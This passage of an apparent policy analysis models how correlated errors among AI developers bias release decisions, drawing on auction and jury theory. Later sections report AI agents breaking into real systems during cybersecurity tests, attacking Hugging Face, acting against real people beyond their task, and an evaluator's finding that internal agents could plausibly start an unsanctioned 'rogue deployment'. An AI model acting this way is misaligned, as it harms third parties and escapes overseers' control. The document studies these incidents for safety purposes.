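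This helps answer whether companies lost money on crowded tracts because they ignored the winner's curse, a question the 1987 study by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau left open. They apparently allowed for it. On the less competitive tracts, however, companies overbid because they overestimated the tracts' value.

In 2002 Han Hong and Matthew Shum used bids from New Jersey's procurement auctions to estimate how the number of bidders affects what the state pays. As in insurance, the lowest quote wins. For a large subset of the contracts, they estimated that the state's median cost rises as more firms compete. Firms that correct for winning quote higher when they face more rivals, and this can outweigh the usual pressure to undercut.

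Their estimates are weak evidence that firms make the correction, because the method works backward from the bids by assuming that firms bid in equilibrium. Eyster and Rabin note that most empirical work on auctions makes this assumption. The oil evidence is stronger on this point because the tracts' eventual production measures their value independently of the bids.

AI developers are a few large organisations with specialist staff, so they resemble oil companies more than the undergraduates in laboratory auctions. Atlantic Refining noticed its losses and assigned researchers to explain them, which no laboratory subject can do. It could notice them because it bought many leases and a dry well is hard to misinterpret. But AI developers make far fewer major release decisions, and an uneventful release doesn't show that the decision was sound. If a system had a 5 percent chance of causing a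 disaster, its release would usually be uneventful whether the developer had estimated the chance at 1 percent or 5 percent.

### Language models as bidders

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024), Shah, Zhu and colleagues had five language models bid in auctions, each only against copies of itself. Every copy received its own signal and an instruction to maximise expected profit. Each auction in the main experiments was separate, so the models had no past results to learn from. The paper reports the winner's average profit with different numbers of bidders for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 2024 model they studied most closely.

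| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners who made money | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners who made money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | –2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | –4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | –5.46 | 4% | –2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | –5.55 | 0% | –2.83 | 12% |

As with people, losses grew with the number of bidders and were worse in first-price auctions. In the paper's standard common-value auction, the object is worth between 20 and 29, and a signal can be off by as much as 20. If the seven-bidder auctions used the same numbers, an average loss of 5.55 means that winners paid about 30 on average, which is more than the object could be worth. Even with no rivals, a sensible bidder who knew the range would shrink such a noisy signal heavily toward the middle of it. Some of GPT-4o's losses may therefore have come from shrinking its signal too little,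 as well as from failing to correct for winning.

A more capable model did better but not perfectly. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes in sealed-bid auctions with private values, deviating by less than 1.4 percent on average. In common-value auctions it deviated by about 30 percent under first-price rules and 15 percent under second-price rules. Shah and colleagues scale deviations differently for the two kinds of value, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. The model could evidently calculate an equilibrium bid when it knew its own value, but it had more trouble when it had to infer the value from winning.

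All five models are old by late 2026, so these losses shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how current models would bid. The experiment does show that a model can be good at ordinary bidding and still bad at this inference. Unlike the bidders in a human auction, copies of one model share any flaw in their reasoning, so a faulty bidding rule affects every bidder at once. An organisation that asked several copies of a model whether to release a system would have the same problem, even if it gave each copy different evidence.

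### Counting the same evidence twice

Bidders who suffer the winner's curse learn too little from other people's actions, but people can also read too much into what others tell them. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann showed this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), where they paid participants for accurate estimates of an unknown number.

Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, unbiased signal of the number. Participants saw A's signal directly. They also saw reports from three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's signal with the signal from one of the other computers. In a control group, the intermediaries passed on the signals from B, C and D. The experimenters explained the arrangement to everyone, so participants in both groups had enough information to recover all four original signals.

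Suppose A's signal is 100 and the other three are all 60. Each intermediary averages its own signal with A's and reports 80. Someone who treats the four reports as independent would average 100, 80, 80 and 80 to get 85. But doubling each intermediary's report and subtracting A's signal recovers the original 60, and the average of the four original signals is 70. The naive average gives A's signal 62.5 percent of the weight, when it should have 25 percent.

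Many participants made this mistake, and their estimates moved too far toward A's signal. Others corrected for the overlap almost completely. Most participants could do the calculation, but in a moderately complicated setting many did not think to look for the overlap. Directing their attention to the correlation and to the original signals improved their estimates considerably.

The participants knew exactly how the reports overlapped, whereas organisations often do not. An AI developer reading three favourable assessments of a system may not know that all three depended on one benchmark, or how heavily each relied on it. But the developer can ask, and a specialist might be more likely than a student to think of asking. The experiment is good evidence that people neglect overlap even when they know about it, but it does not show how often expert organisations do so.

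Bidders in auctions make a similar mistake. In *Second-Price Common Value Auctions with Uncertainty*, Brocas, Carrillo and Castro had two subjects bid for an object. Some information about it was public, some was private and some was unavailable to either bidder. A rational bidder treats public and private information differently, because her rival has already used the public information but doesn't know her private information. The subjects didn't distinguish enough between the two. They also reacted too weakly to both, and they overbid by more than the winner's curse alone would explain.

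People neglect what a rival's low bid implies, yet they give too much weight to a repeated report. One difference is that the report is in front of them, while a bidder has to imagine winning before she can learn anything from it. Cohen and Li think it plausible that people make better inferences from events they observe than from hypothetical ones. A developer considering a release could make both mistakes, counting three favourable assessments based on the same benchmark as separate pieces of evidence while giving little thought to why other developers with similar systems had not released theirs. Both mistakes would make the release look safer than it was. If the three assessments were alarming instead, counting them separately would make the developer too cautious.

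## When one developer can release alone: thresholds under correlated errors

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, expecting them to "do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have introduced wild rabbits before him and had not, but it took only one person who thought it was a good idea. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use this example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse is that when any one of several agents can take a step alone, and each acts on her own estimate of whether it would be good for everyone, the group takes the step too often.

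"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes the curse as having the same basic structure as the winner's curse, because the most optimistic estimate settles the outcome in both. But a bidder wants to buy only if the purchase is good for her, while the agents in the paper's model want to act only if it is good for everyone. Developers with no selfish motive could therefore still release too much.

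Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026) make the connection between auctions and voting precise in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*. If a decision needs k votes out of n, the outcome depends on the kth-highest estimate, much as the price does in an auction of several objects. When one developer can release alone, k is 1, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate. In a majority vote among five, it depends on the third-highest.

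### Five developers and one harmful system

Suppose that releasing a certain kind of system would be harmful, with V = –1. The unit is the typical error in one developer's estimate, so σ = 1. Each developer releases if its own estimate is above zero, which happens by mistake 16 percent of the time. If there are n developers with independent errors, the chance that at least one releases is

1 – Φ(1)ⁿ,

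where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. This is 50 percent for four developers and 58 percent for five. If releasing would be as good as it is bad here (V = 1), five such developers would almost never all hold back. Nearly all the group's mistakes are therefore harmful releases.

These figures assume independent errors. In a note to an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge that real agents are likely to have "non-independent information". They say that allowing for it would take a far more complex model, which they do not build. A simple way to allow for it is to split each error into a shared and a private part, as in the auction model. The results for shared error below are this report's own calculations, which extend their model.

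If every developer uses the release threshold T, the chance that at least one releases is

1 – ∫ φ(c) Φ((T – V – σ√ρ·c) / (σ√(1 – ρ)))ⁿ dc.

Here c is the shared error measured in its own standard deviations, and φ is the standard normal density. Once c is fixed, only the private errors vary. Because they are independent, the chance that all n estimates fall below T is the chance for one developer raised to the power n. The integral averages this over the possible shared errors.

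For five developers with V = –1 and T = 0, the results are as follows.

| Error correlation ρ | At least one developer releases | A majority votes to release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 15% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

Each developer is wrong 16 percent of the time in every row, so on average 0.8 of the five want to release. Correlation changes only how those mistakes are spread across occasions. When errors are independent, the mistakes fall on many different occasions. Any one of them is enough for a harmful release if developers can act alone, but a vote would prevent nearly all of these releases. When errors are correlated, there are fewer occasions on which anyone wants to release, but several developers usually want to at once, and they can win a vote. At ρ = 1 all five have the same estimate, so voting makes no difference.

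*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves more generally that when committee members share part of their error, the chance that at least one approves always falls as the correlation rises. It also shows that adding members cannot reduce the error rate of a majority vote below a certain minimum. In the example with ρ = 0.5, a majority would still vote for the harmful release 8 percent of the time even with an unlimited number of developers. If any developer can release alone, adding developers makes a harmful release almost certain.

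The chance of a lone release falls from 58 to 41 percent if shared error replaces private error. If the developers instead keep their private errors of 1 and also acquire a shared error of 1, the chance falls only to 55 percent, while the majority's error rate rises from 3 to 19 percent. Adding shared error would therefore make voting much less reliable and do almost nothing to prevent lone mistakes.

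### The release threshold

A developer's choice makes a difference only if every other developer has declined to release. This decisive case corresponds to winning an auction. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recommends that each agent assume she is in the decisive case when she estimates the value of acting.

The paper calculates the best threshold when V follows a standard normal distribution and each estimate has an independent error with the same distribution. A single developer should release whenever its estimate is above zero. With two developers, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

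To find the threshold when errors are correlated, suppose that all the developers raise T very slightly. This changes the outcome only if the highest estimate is almost exactly T. If releases in those cases do harm on average, the threshold should be higher, and if they do good, it should be lower. At the best threshold they do neither:

E[V | X_i = T, and every other estimate is below T] = 0.

With two developers there is a fairly simple solution. If one developer's estimate is T, the expected value of V is T/2, because the prior and the estimate are equally reliable. Learning that the other estimate is below T reduces this by (a/2)·φ(aT/2)/Φ(aT/2), where a = √(2(1 – ρ)/(3 + ρ)). The two amounts cancel when

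T = a · φ(aT/2)/Φ(aT/2).

At ρ = 0, a is 0.82 and the threshold is 0.54, as in the paper. At ρ = 1, both a and the threshold are zero. For more developers, the condition has to be solved numerically.

| Error correlation ρ | Two developers | Four developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

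When developers share most of their error, learning that the others were less optimistic is only slightly bad news. This weakens the winner's curse and lowers the threshold.

The threshold of zero at ρ = 1 depends on the prior having a mean of zero. Shrinking a positive estimate toward zero never makes it negative, so shrinkage doesn't affect the decision. Suppose instead that systems of this kind are harmful on average, with a prior mean of –1. An estimate of 1 then shrinks halfway toward –1, to zero, so the threshold at ρ = 1 is 1. Developers with identical evidence therefore can't simply take it at face value. In general, identical evidence lowers the threshold to the one a developer should use if it were the only developer, which could still be very high if most such systems are dangerous.

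### Whether rational developers are cursed

An online essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that many people who invoke the curse leave out that it applies only to agents who ignore the decisive case. It accepts the formal result in the original paper, which also explains how rational agents could manage the curse. The essay adds a game-theoretic argument that if agents share the same goal, acting on one's own estimate is generally not an equilibrium.

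Suppose a release is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five developers gets a favourable or unfavourable signal that is right 75 percent of the time. The signals are independent given the truth. If every developer releases on a favourable signal, one developer's choice decides the outcome only when the other four signals are unfavourable. In that case, even if the developer's own signal is favourable, the chance that the release is good is only 1 in 28, so the developer should hold back.

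But if every developer reasons this way and never releases, a developer learns nothing about the others' signals from the fact that they haven't released. A favourable signal then again means a 75 percent chance that the release is good, so the developer should release. In equilibrium, each developer releases on a favourable signal only some of the time, with a probability that gives releasing and holding back the same expected payoff.

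With fifteen developers this probability is about 15 percent. The error rates are then as follows.

| Fifteen developers, each right 75% of the time | Harmful system released | Good system withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Each releases on a favourable signal | 99% | almost never |
| Equilibrium | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Rational developers therefore avoid near-certain disaster, but they still do far worse than a vote would, as the essay itself emphasizes.

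The argument comes from work on juries. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, any one juror can force an acquittal, just as any one developer can force a release. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant if jurors vote strategically. Each juror leans toward convicting because her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, which suggests guilt. The equivalent error here is that nobody releases a good system, which happens 14 percent of the time with five developers and 18 percent with fifteen.

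A company seems unlikely to decide at random whether to release a system. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) shows that the randomness largely disappears if signals can take a continuous range of values. In one equilibrium, each juror then votes to convict when her signal is above a fixed cutoff, which corresponds to a developer's release threshold. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves a related result for unilateral action. If identical agents with the same goal all use the best shared strategy, none of them can improve the outcome by changing only her own. The thresholds of 0.54 and 1 are therefore also equilibria.

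How well thresholds can work with many developers depends on how strong a single piece of evidence can be. Duggan and Martinelli concluded that unanimous juries keep making mistakes however large they are. Di Tillio and colleagues show that this depends on whether extreme enough signals are almost conclusive. If they are, the mistakes eventually vanish as the jury grows. A signal that is right 75 percent of the time is never almost conclusive, but a high enough estimate is when errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Shared error removes this advantage, because an extremely high estimate might only mean that the common test was badly wrong.

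The curse is not inevitable, as the essay argues. It cites a jury experiment in which people's votes reflected these strategic considerations, and evidence that oil companies bid rationally. But most beginners in laboratory auctions did not make the equivalent inference.

### What the developers need to know about ρ

Armstrong's proof covers any pattern of correlation in the agents' evidence, as long as the agents are interchangeable. But to work out the best strategy, the agents need to know how likely every combination of observations is in every state of the world. In the model with shared and private errors, that includes knowing ρ.

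The table shows the average gain five developers achieve when they get ρ wrong, as a percentage of the average gain of a perfectly informed decision-maker, who would release exactly when V is positive. The prior is the same as before, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the total error is 1.

| True ρ | Threshold 1.13 (assumes ρ = 0) | Threshold 0.81 (assumes ρ = 0.5) | Threshold 0 (assumes ρ = 1) | Majority vote | One named developer decides |
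|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 80% | 53% | 88% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 76% | 63% | 78% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 62% | 68% | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

Developers who wrongly assume their errors are independent set their thresholds too high and withhold good systems. They lose little if half their error is shared, but at ρ = 0.9 they would do better to release whenever their own estimate is positive. It is worse to assume that all error is shared when the errors are independent, because developers then achieve only 53 percent instead of 83. Assuming ρ = 0.5 is a fairly safe compromise, which loses at most 11 percentage points in this example.

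Li and Hai measured how much is lost by wrongly assuming that voters' errors are independent. They had 28 language models vote on whether facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions were correct. For each committee of models, they chose how many approvals to require based on how bad it was to accept something wrong compared with rejecting something right. This reduced the average loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50, even when they assumed independent errors. Using the measured correlations changed the number of approvals required in 41 percent of cases but only reduced the average loss further to 50.77.

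This fits the small penalty in the second row of the table, since the average correlations between open-weight models from different families were about 0.6. Li and Hai could estimate these correlations because every item had a known answer. Developers judging a new danger have no known answers to check against, so their estimates could be off by much more than the gap between 0.5 and 0.6.

The correlation between errors can also differ between good and bad cases, which a single ρ cannot represent. Li and Hai show that if errors are more strongly correlated for bad proposals than for good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a large majority. For instance, some dangerous systems might cause the same false negative in every developer's tests, while harmless systems cause scattered false alarms. A few dissenting estimates would then be mildly reassuring.

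A group that doesn't know how correlated its members' errors are could let one member decide. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* illustrates this with a rule that only the tallest person able to act may do so, and she acts if she thinks it worthwhile. The rule is arbitrary, but it removes the curse because it doesn't select anyone for optimism. It also works equally well at every ρ, as the last column shows, because the other developers' errors no longer matter.

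de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, provide a better reason to rely on a single source. They consider a decision-maker who knows how accurate each source is but nothing about how the sources are related, and who wants the best guaranteed result. If there are two possible states and two possible actions, the answer is to use the most accurate source and ignore the rest. In their example, a treatment helps patients with Covid and harms patients with flu, and a doctor can observe a cough and a fever. Treating on the basis of the cough alone guarantees an average benefit of 8.5, and no rule that combines the two symptoms can guarantee more.

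This rule protects against patterns of error that a shared-error model excludes. Suppose that each of five developers is wrong 16 percent of the time, but whenever any of them is wrong, exactly three are. A majority would then be wrong 26 percent of the time. But in the table, a majority vote does at least as well as one named developer at every ρ. Ignoring four developers' evidence is therefore hard to justify unless such a pattern is a serious possibility.

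### When a vote is worth holding

Voting helps most when errors are independent and developers would otherwise act on their own estimates, raising their achievement from 53 to 88 percent. If they already use the right thresholds, a vote adds 5 percentage points at ρ = 0, 2 points at ρ = 0.5 and less than 1 at ρ = 0.9. Even pooling all five estimates would achieve only 79 percent at ρ = 0.5. When developers correct for the decisive case and share half their error, most of the remaining loss comes from the shared error.

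Another advantage of a vote is that nobody has to calculate a threshold. The philosophers doubt that people can usually do the full calculation, and suggest simpler rules that would also reduce the curse. Agents could follow existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. The last rule requires no communication, though it works less well if optimists overestimate how many others agree with them.

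In a precedent for collective restraint, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines. Because the scientists could talk to each other and reached a consensus, their example shows that a group can stop lone action, but not that rivals could do so by vote.

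The result also depends on who gets to vote. The paper suggests including only those who could take the step, since they are easy to identify, but warns that this could bias the result, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to take it. If some AI companies declined to build a dangerous kind of system, only the companies that built one would vote on releasing it. Their estimates would be too favourable on average, which would bias a majority vote among them. The paper also questions whether a participant who intends to ignore an unfavourable result should have a vote.

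One objection to such rules is that lone dissenters have often been right. Galileo defied the Church, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. Bostrom and colleagues reply that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that acting alone offset an existing bias. They also suggest that innovators' good record could partly be luck. If the results of innovations are correlated, centuries of apparently separate successes may amount to a single successful bet on science, which would make them weaker evidence about the next risky technology than their number suggests.

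Institutions often prevent one optimist from deciding the outcome alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger, and so she has much less reason to raise her threshold. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three. A developer's threshold should therefore depend partly on what happens after release. A mistaken release would do less harm if a regulator or the developer itself could reliably detect the problem and withdraw the system in time. But if people could copy the system and keep using it, the most optimistic developer's estimate would decide the outcome for everyone.

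## Which risk evidence AI developers share

A developer that is more optimistic than its rivals should correct its estimate a lot if their errors are independent, and hardly at all if they share most of their error. How much error they share depends on where they get their evidence. Documents from companies and outside evaluators in 2025 and 2026 describe many of the sources but don't give a value for ρ.

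### Shared and private sources

Anyone can read published research and run published tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, for example, lists Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies can adopt safety methods once somebody publishes them.

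Developers also share outside evaluators. The research organisation METR examined internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). The security company Gray Swan also tests several developers' models.

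Other evidence usually stays inside one company.

| Evidence | Who sees it | Where its errors mostly go |
|---|---|---|
| Published research, open-source tests | everyone | shared error |
| An outside evaluator's public report | everyone | shared error |
| An outside evaluator's private report on one company | that company and the evaluator | both, since the evaluator uses similar methods elsewhere |
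| Internal tests | the developer, unless it publishes them | private error |
| Training records, monitoring data, unreleased models | the developer and any evaluator it lets in | private error |

The last column is only a rough guide, because separate in-house tests can rest on the same mistaken assumption. Safety teams can also interpret the same public report differently, as people did when bidding on identical tables of numbers.

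### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests. They exchanged test results but not training records or unreleased models.

The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned in Anthropic's tests, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse.

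Anthropic's results gave OpenAI a second measurement of models it had already tested. They confirmed OpenAI's finding that its reasoning models were the most robust, and covered situations outside its usual tests, including whistleblowing. Both kinds of result can reduce private error. But if each company adopts the other's tests, a flaw in either set of tests will affect both companies.

A calculation shows the two effects together. Suppose two developers are judging a system that would be harmful to release (V = –1), and each releases it if its estimate of V is above zero. Each has one test with an error of 1, and the errors are independent. The developers can each rely on their own test, or exchange results and both use the average.

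| | Own test only | Average of both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Error of each developer's estimate | 1 | 0.71 |
| Error correlation ρ | 0 | 1 |
| At least one developer releases | 29% | 8% |
| Both would release | 3% | 8% |

When two developers exchange results, a harmful release becomes much less likely, but the two are more likely to be wrong at the same time. The exchange is clearly worthwhile if a single release is enough to do the damage. After the exchange, however, the second developer's approval provides no evidence of safety beyond what the first's provides.

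The real exercise probably helped less than this. OpenAI noted that many of Anthropic's tests closely matched its own research priorities, so the two companies' errors may already have overlapped. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude hostile prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's models. Such a test is likely to miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude and make it look safer than it is. The automatic grader also made mistakes. After OpenAI allowed for these mistakes in one jailbreak test, the Claude models performed about as well as o3.

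### One evaluator for four companies

METR's exercise used more private evidence. The four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could have made one very hard to shut down.

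METR could compare evidence that the companies don't normally show each other, which should help it recognise errors peculiar to one company. The companies learned less about their rivals. Each received a private report and decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A developer reading the public report would therefore struggle to tell whether it was more optimistic than the others, which it needs to know to correct for the winner's curse.

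If all four companies rely on METR's conclusions, any error in those conclusions would bias their judgments in the same direction. METR described several features of the process that could make its report too favourable. A company could withdraw silently at any point before approving its information for publication. Companies could also redact information, and METR disclosed redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and these features don't show that they are wrong.

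A company that combines METR's conclusion with its own records could also count some of this evidence twice, because METR relied partly on information from the companies. METR's sources included public system cards, in which developers describe their models' safety tests, and incidents that companies had reported to it privately, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic has begun doing this, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators would see evidence that rivals rarely share. It would be better if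 the companies did not all choose the same evaluator, since a second one with different methods could catch what the first missed.

### One faulty test environment

Cybersecurity tests run by a company called Irregular in 2026 are an unusually clear example of an error shared by AI developers. During the tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The four companies disclosed the incidents separately over seven weeks. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then confirmed the incidents were all part of the same issue.

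Someone who treated the four announcements as independent would have overestimated how often models escape from well-built test environments. In this case, the shared error made the systems look more dangerous.

EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) dates one of Anthropic's incidents to January, Google's to May and Meta's to early July, so "the same issue" can hardly mean a single occasion. The faulty setup either lasted for months or recurred. It explains how the models reached real systems, but not everything they did there. Anthropic's later assessment found biased reasoning and reckless behaviour by its models, which is some evidence of danger even after allowing for Irregular's mistake.

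The AI Security Institute had a similar incident after deliberately giving agents internet access for a cybersecurity test. Some of the agents acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. Because this incident didn't depend on Irregular's mistake, it is more informative about the models than another case from Irregular would have been. The institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and had resumed most of its testing by October (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A pause like this can leave several developers without the same evidence at once.

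Sharing information also helped to uncover the problem. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic started reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026), and found three incidents in about 141,000 test runs. It found a fourth in August while gathering records to share with METR, an evaluator that had requested them. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic already had the evidence, but OpenAI's disclosure and METR's request gave it reasons to look.

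### What agreement leaves unsettled

Suppose five developers all conclude that a certain kind of system is safe. Their estimates, like the oil companies', can determine only V + C, the true value plus the shared error. The developers could therefore give the same estimates if the system is safe and they judged it accurately, or if it is dangerous and a common test made it look safe.

Even with estimates for many systems, estimating ρ, the correlation between developers' errors, requires knowing how safe the systems actually were. Suppose two developers' estimates have a correlation of 0.75 across a large number of systems. Then ρ could be 0, if the systems differ in safety and the developers' errors are independent, or 0.75, if the systems are all equally safe and only the errors vary, or anything in between.

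### How to measure ρ

One way to measure ρ is to have several developers record forecasts about the same system before its release. They might predict how many serious cases of misuse it will cause in its first six months. Let X_ik be developer i's forecast for system k, and let V_k be the outcome. The developer's error is then

ε_ik = X_ik – V_k,

and an estimate of ρ is

(average of ε_ik · ε_jk over all systems and pairs of developers) / (average of ε_ik² over all systems and developers).

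If two developers tend to err in the same direction on the same systems, the numerator is large and so is the estimate. Researchers should not subtract each developer's average error first, because this would hide a mistake that every developer makes every time.

Such an estimate would need many releases. If two developers made forecasts for twenty systems and the estimate was 0.5, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8. With five developers, the range would narrow to roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The outcomes would also come only from released systems, and so would overrepresent those that at least one developer had judged too favourably.

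A larger difficulty is that the most important outcomes are rare. Researchers can count jailbreaks or cases of misuse, but they can't wait for enough catastrophes to do the same. Developers' errors about jailbreaks might also be much more or much less correlated than their errors about losing control of a system.

Researchers could get answers sooner by training models with planted flaws, in the form of known dangerous behaviours, giving copies to several developers, and recording which flaws each developer's tests missed. Two developers who each missed 20 percent of the flaws would both miss only 4 percent if their misses were independent. If they both missed 12 percent, a ρ of about 0.75 in the shared-error model would explain the overlap. The result would depend on how closely the planted flaws resembled real ones.

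No one measured ρ in the cases above. OpenAI noted that its 2025 tests explored what models might try to do and did not estimate real-world likelihoods, so there are no forecasts to compare with outcomes. The earlier correlations of about 0.4 and 0.6 came from language models answering questions with known answers. ρ should be treated as unknown for developers' judgments about whether to release a system.

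### Antitrust limits on safety talks

US antitrust rules stopped the largest oil companies from pooling their estimates through joint bids, and AI developers are now unsure how much they may discuss with each other. In his September essay, Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, but acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging". He asked the US government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026) reported this request in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

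Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start this work. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The case rests almost entirely on public statements, and the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down independently or asking for an exemption. But they cite Amodei's remarks about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. If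 courts accept that argument, companies will have a reason not to ask publicly whether a safety discussion is legal.

The suit is about an agreement to slow down, which in the model resembles agreeing on a release threshold. Exchanging test results changes what each developer believes but leaves it free to choose its own threshold. The 2025 exercise was an exchange of this kind, and the companies published the results. Evidence about unreleased models is more sensitive, because it could reveal what a rival plans to sell and when.

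The companies seem unlikely to get an exemption easily. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could use it to stifle competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls their request "a ruse" and proposes another structure for safety talks.

Outside evaluators can partly solve the problem. In METR's exercise, four competing companies gave METR private evidence without having to show it to each other. METR could then warn each company about its own risks, but each still had to decide alone how much risk to accept.

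## Where an AI race differs from an auction

A bidder who fears she has overestimated an oil tract's value can protect herself by bidding low. If a rival wins, she pays nothing, and the rival bears the loss if the well is dry. A developer that holds back has no such protection, because another company's dangerous system can harm it along with everyone else. Some of the other differences between an AI race and an auction affect a developer's decision more than the winner's curse does.

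### Losers share the harm

Suppose two developers have independent errors, and V and each error have a standard deviation of 1, as before. If both cared only about the common good, each would release when its estimate was above 0.54. Now suppose whoever releases first also gets a private gain of 0.2. Both developers bear the full consequences, V, of any release, and if both want to release, each is equally likely to be first.

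If the rival holds back, releasing brings the developer V + 0.2 instead of nothing. If the rival releases, V happens regardless, and the developer's choice affects only who gets the private gain. In equilibrium, the release threshold falls from 0.54 to 0.05. It would fall only to 0.21 if each developer considered just the cases in which its rival holds back. The rest of the drop comes from the possibility that the harm will happen anyway.

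There is also a worse equilibrium, in which both developers always release. A developer that is certain its rival will release prevents no harm by holding back, so any private gain is enough to justify releasing. Common-value auctions don't create this incentive, because a bidder who expects a rival to overpay is better off letting the rival win.

### No seller and no price

An oil company's overpayment for a lease goes to the government, but if an overoptimistic developer releases a harmful system, nobody receives what the victims lose.

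In a second-price auction, the winner pays less when its rivals are pessimistic, which partly offsets the bad news that their low estimates carry about the item's value. Rivals' pessimism doesn't reduce the harm a developer's system does. The developer also has no reason to shade for profit, because it isn't buying anything.

To get ahead, developers mostly give up time for testing, and they give it up whether or not they come first. In that respect a race is closer to an all-pay auction, where the losers also pay their bids.

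### More than one release

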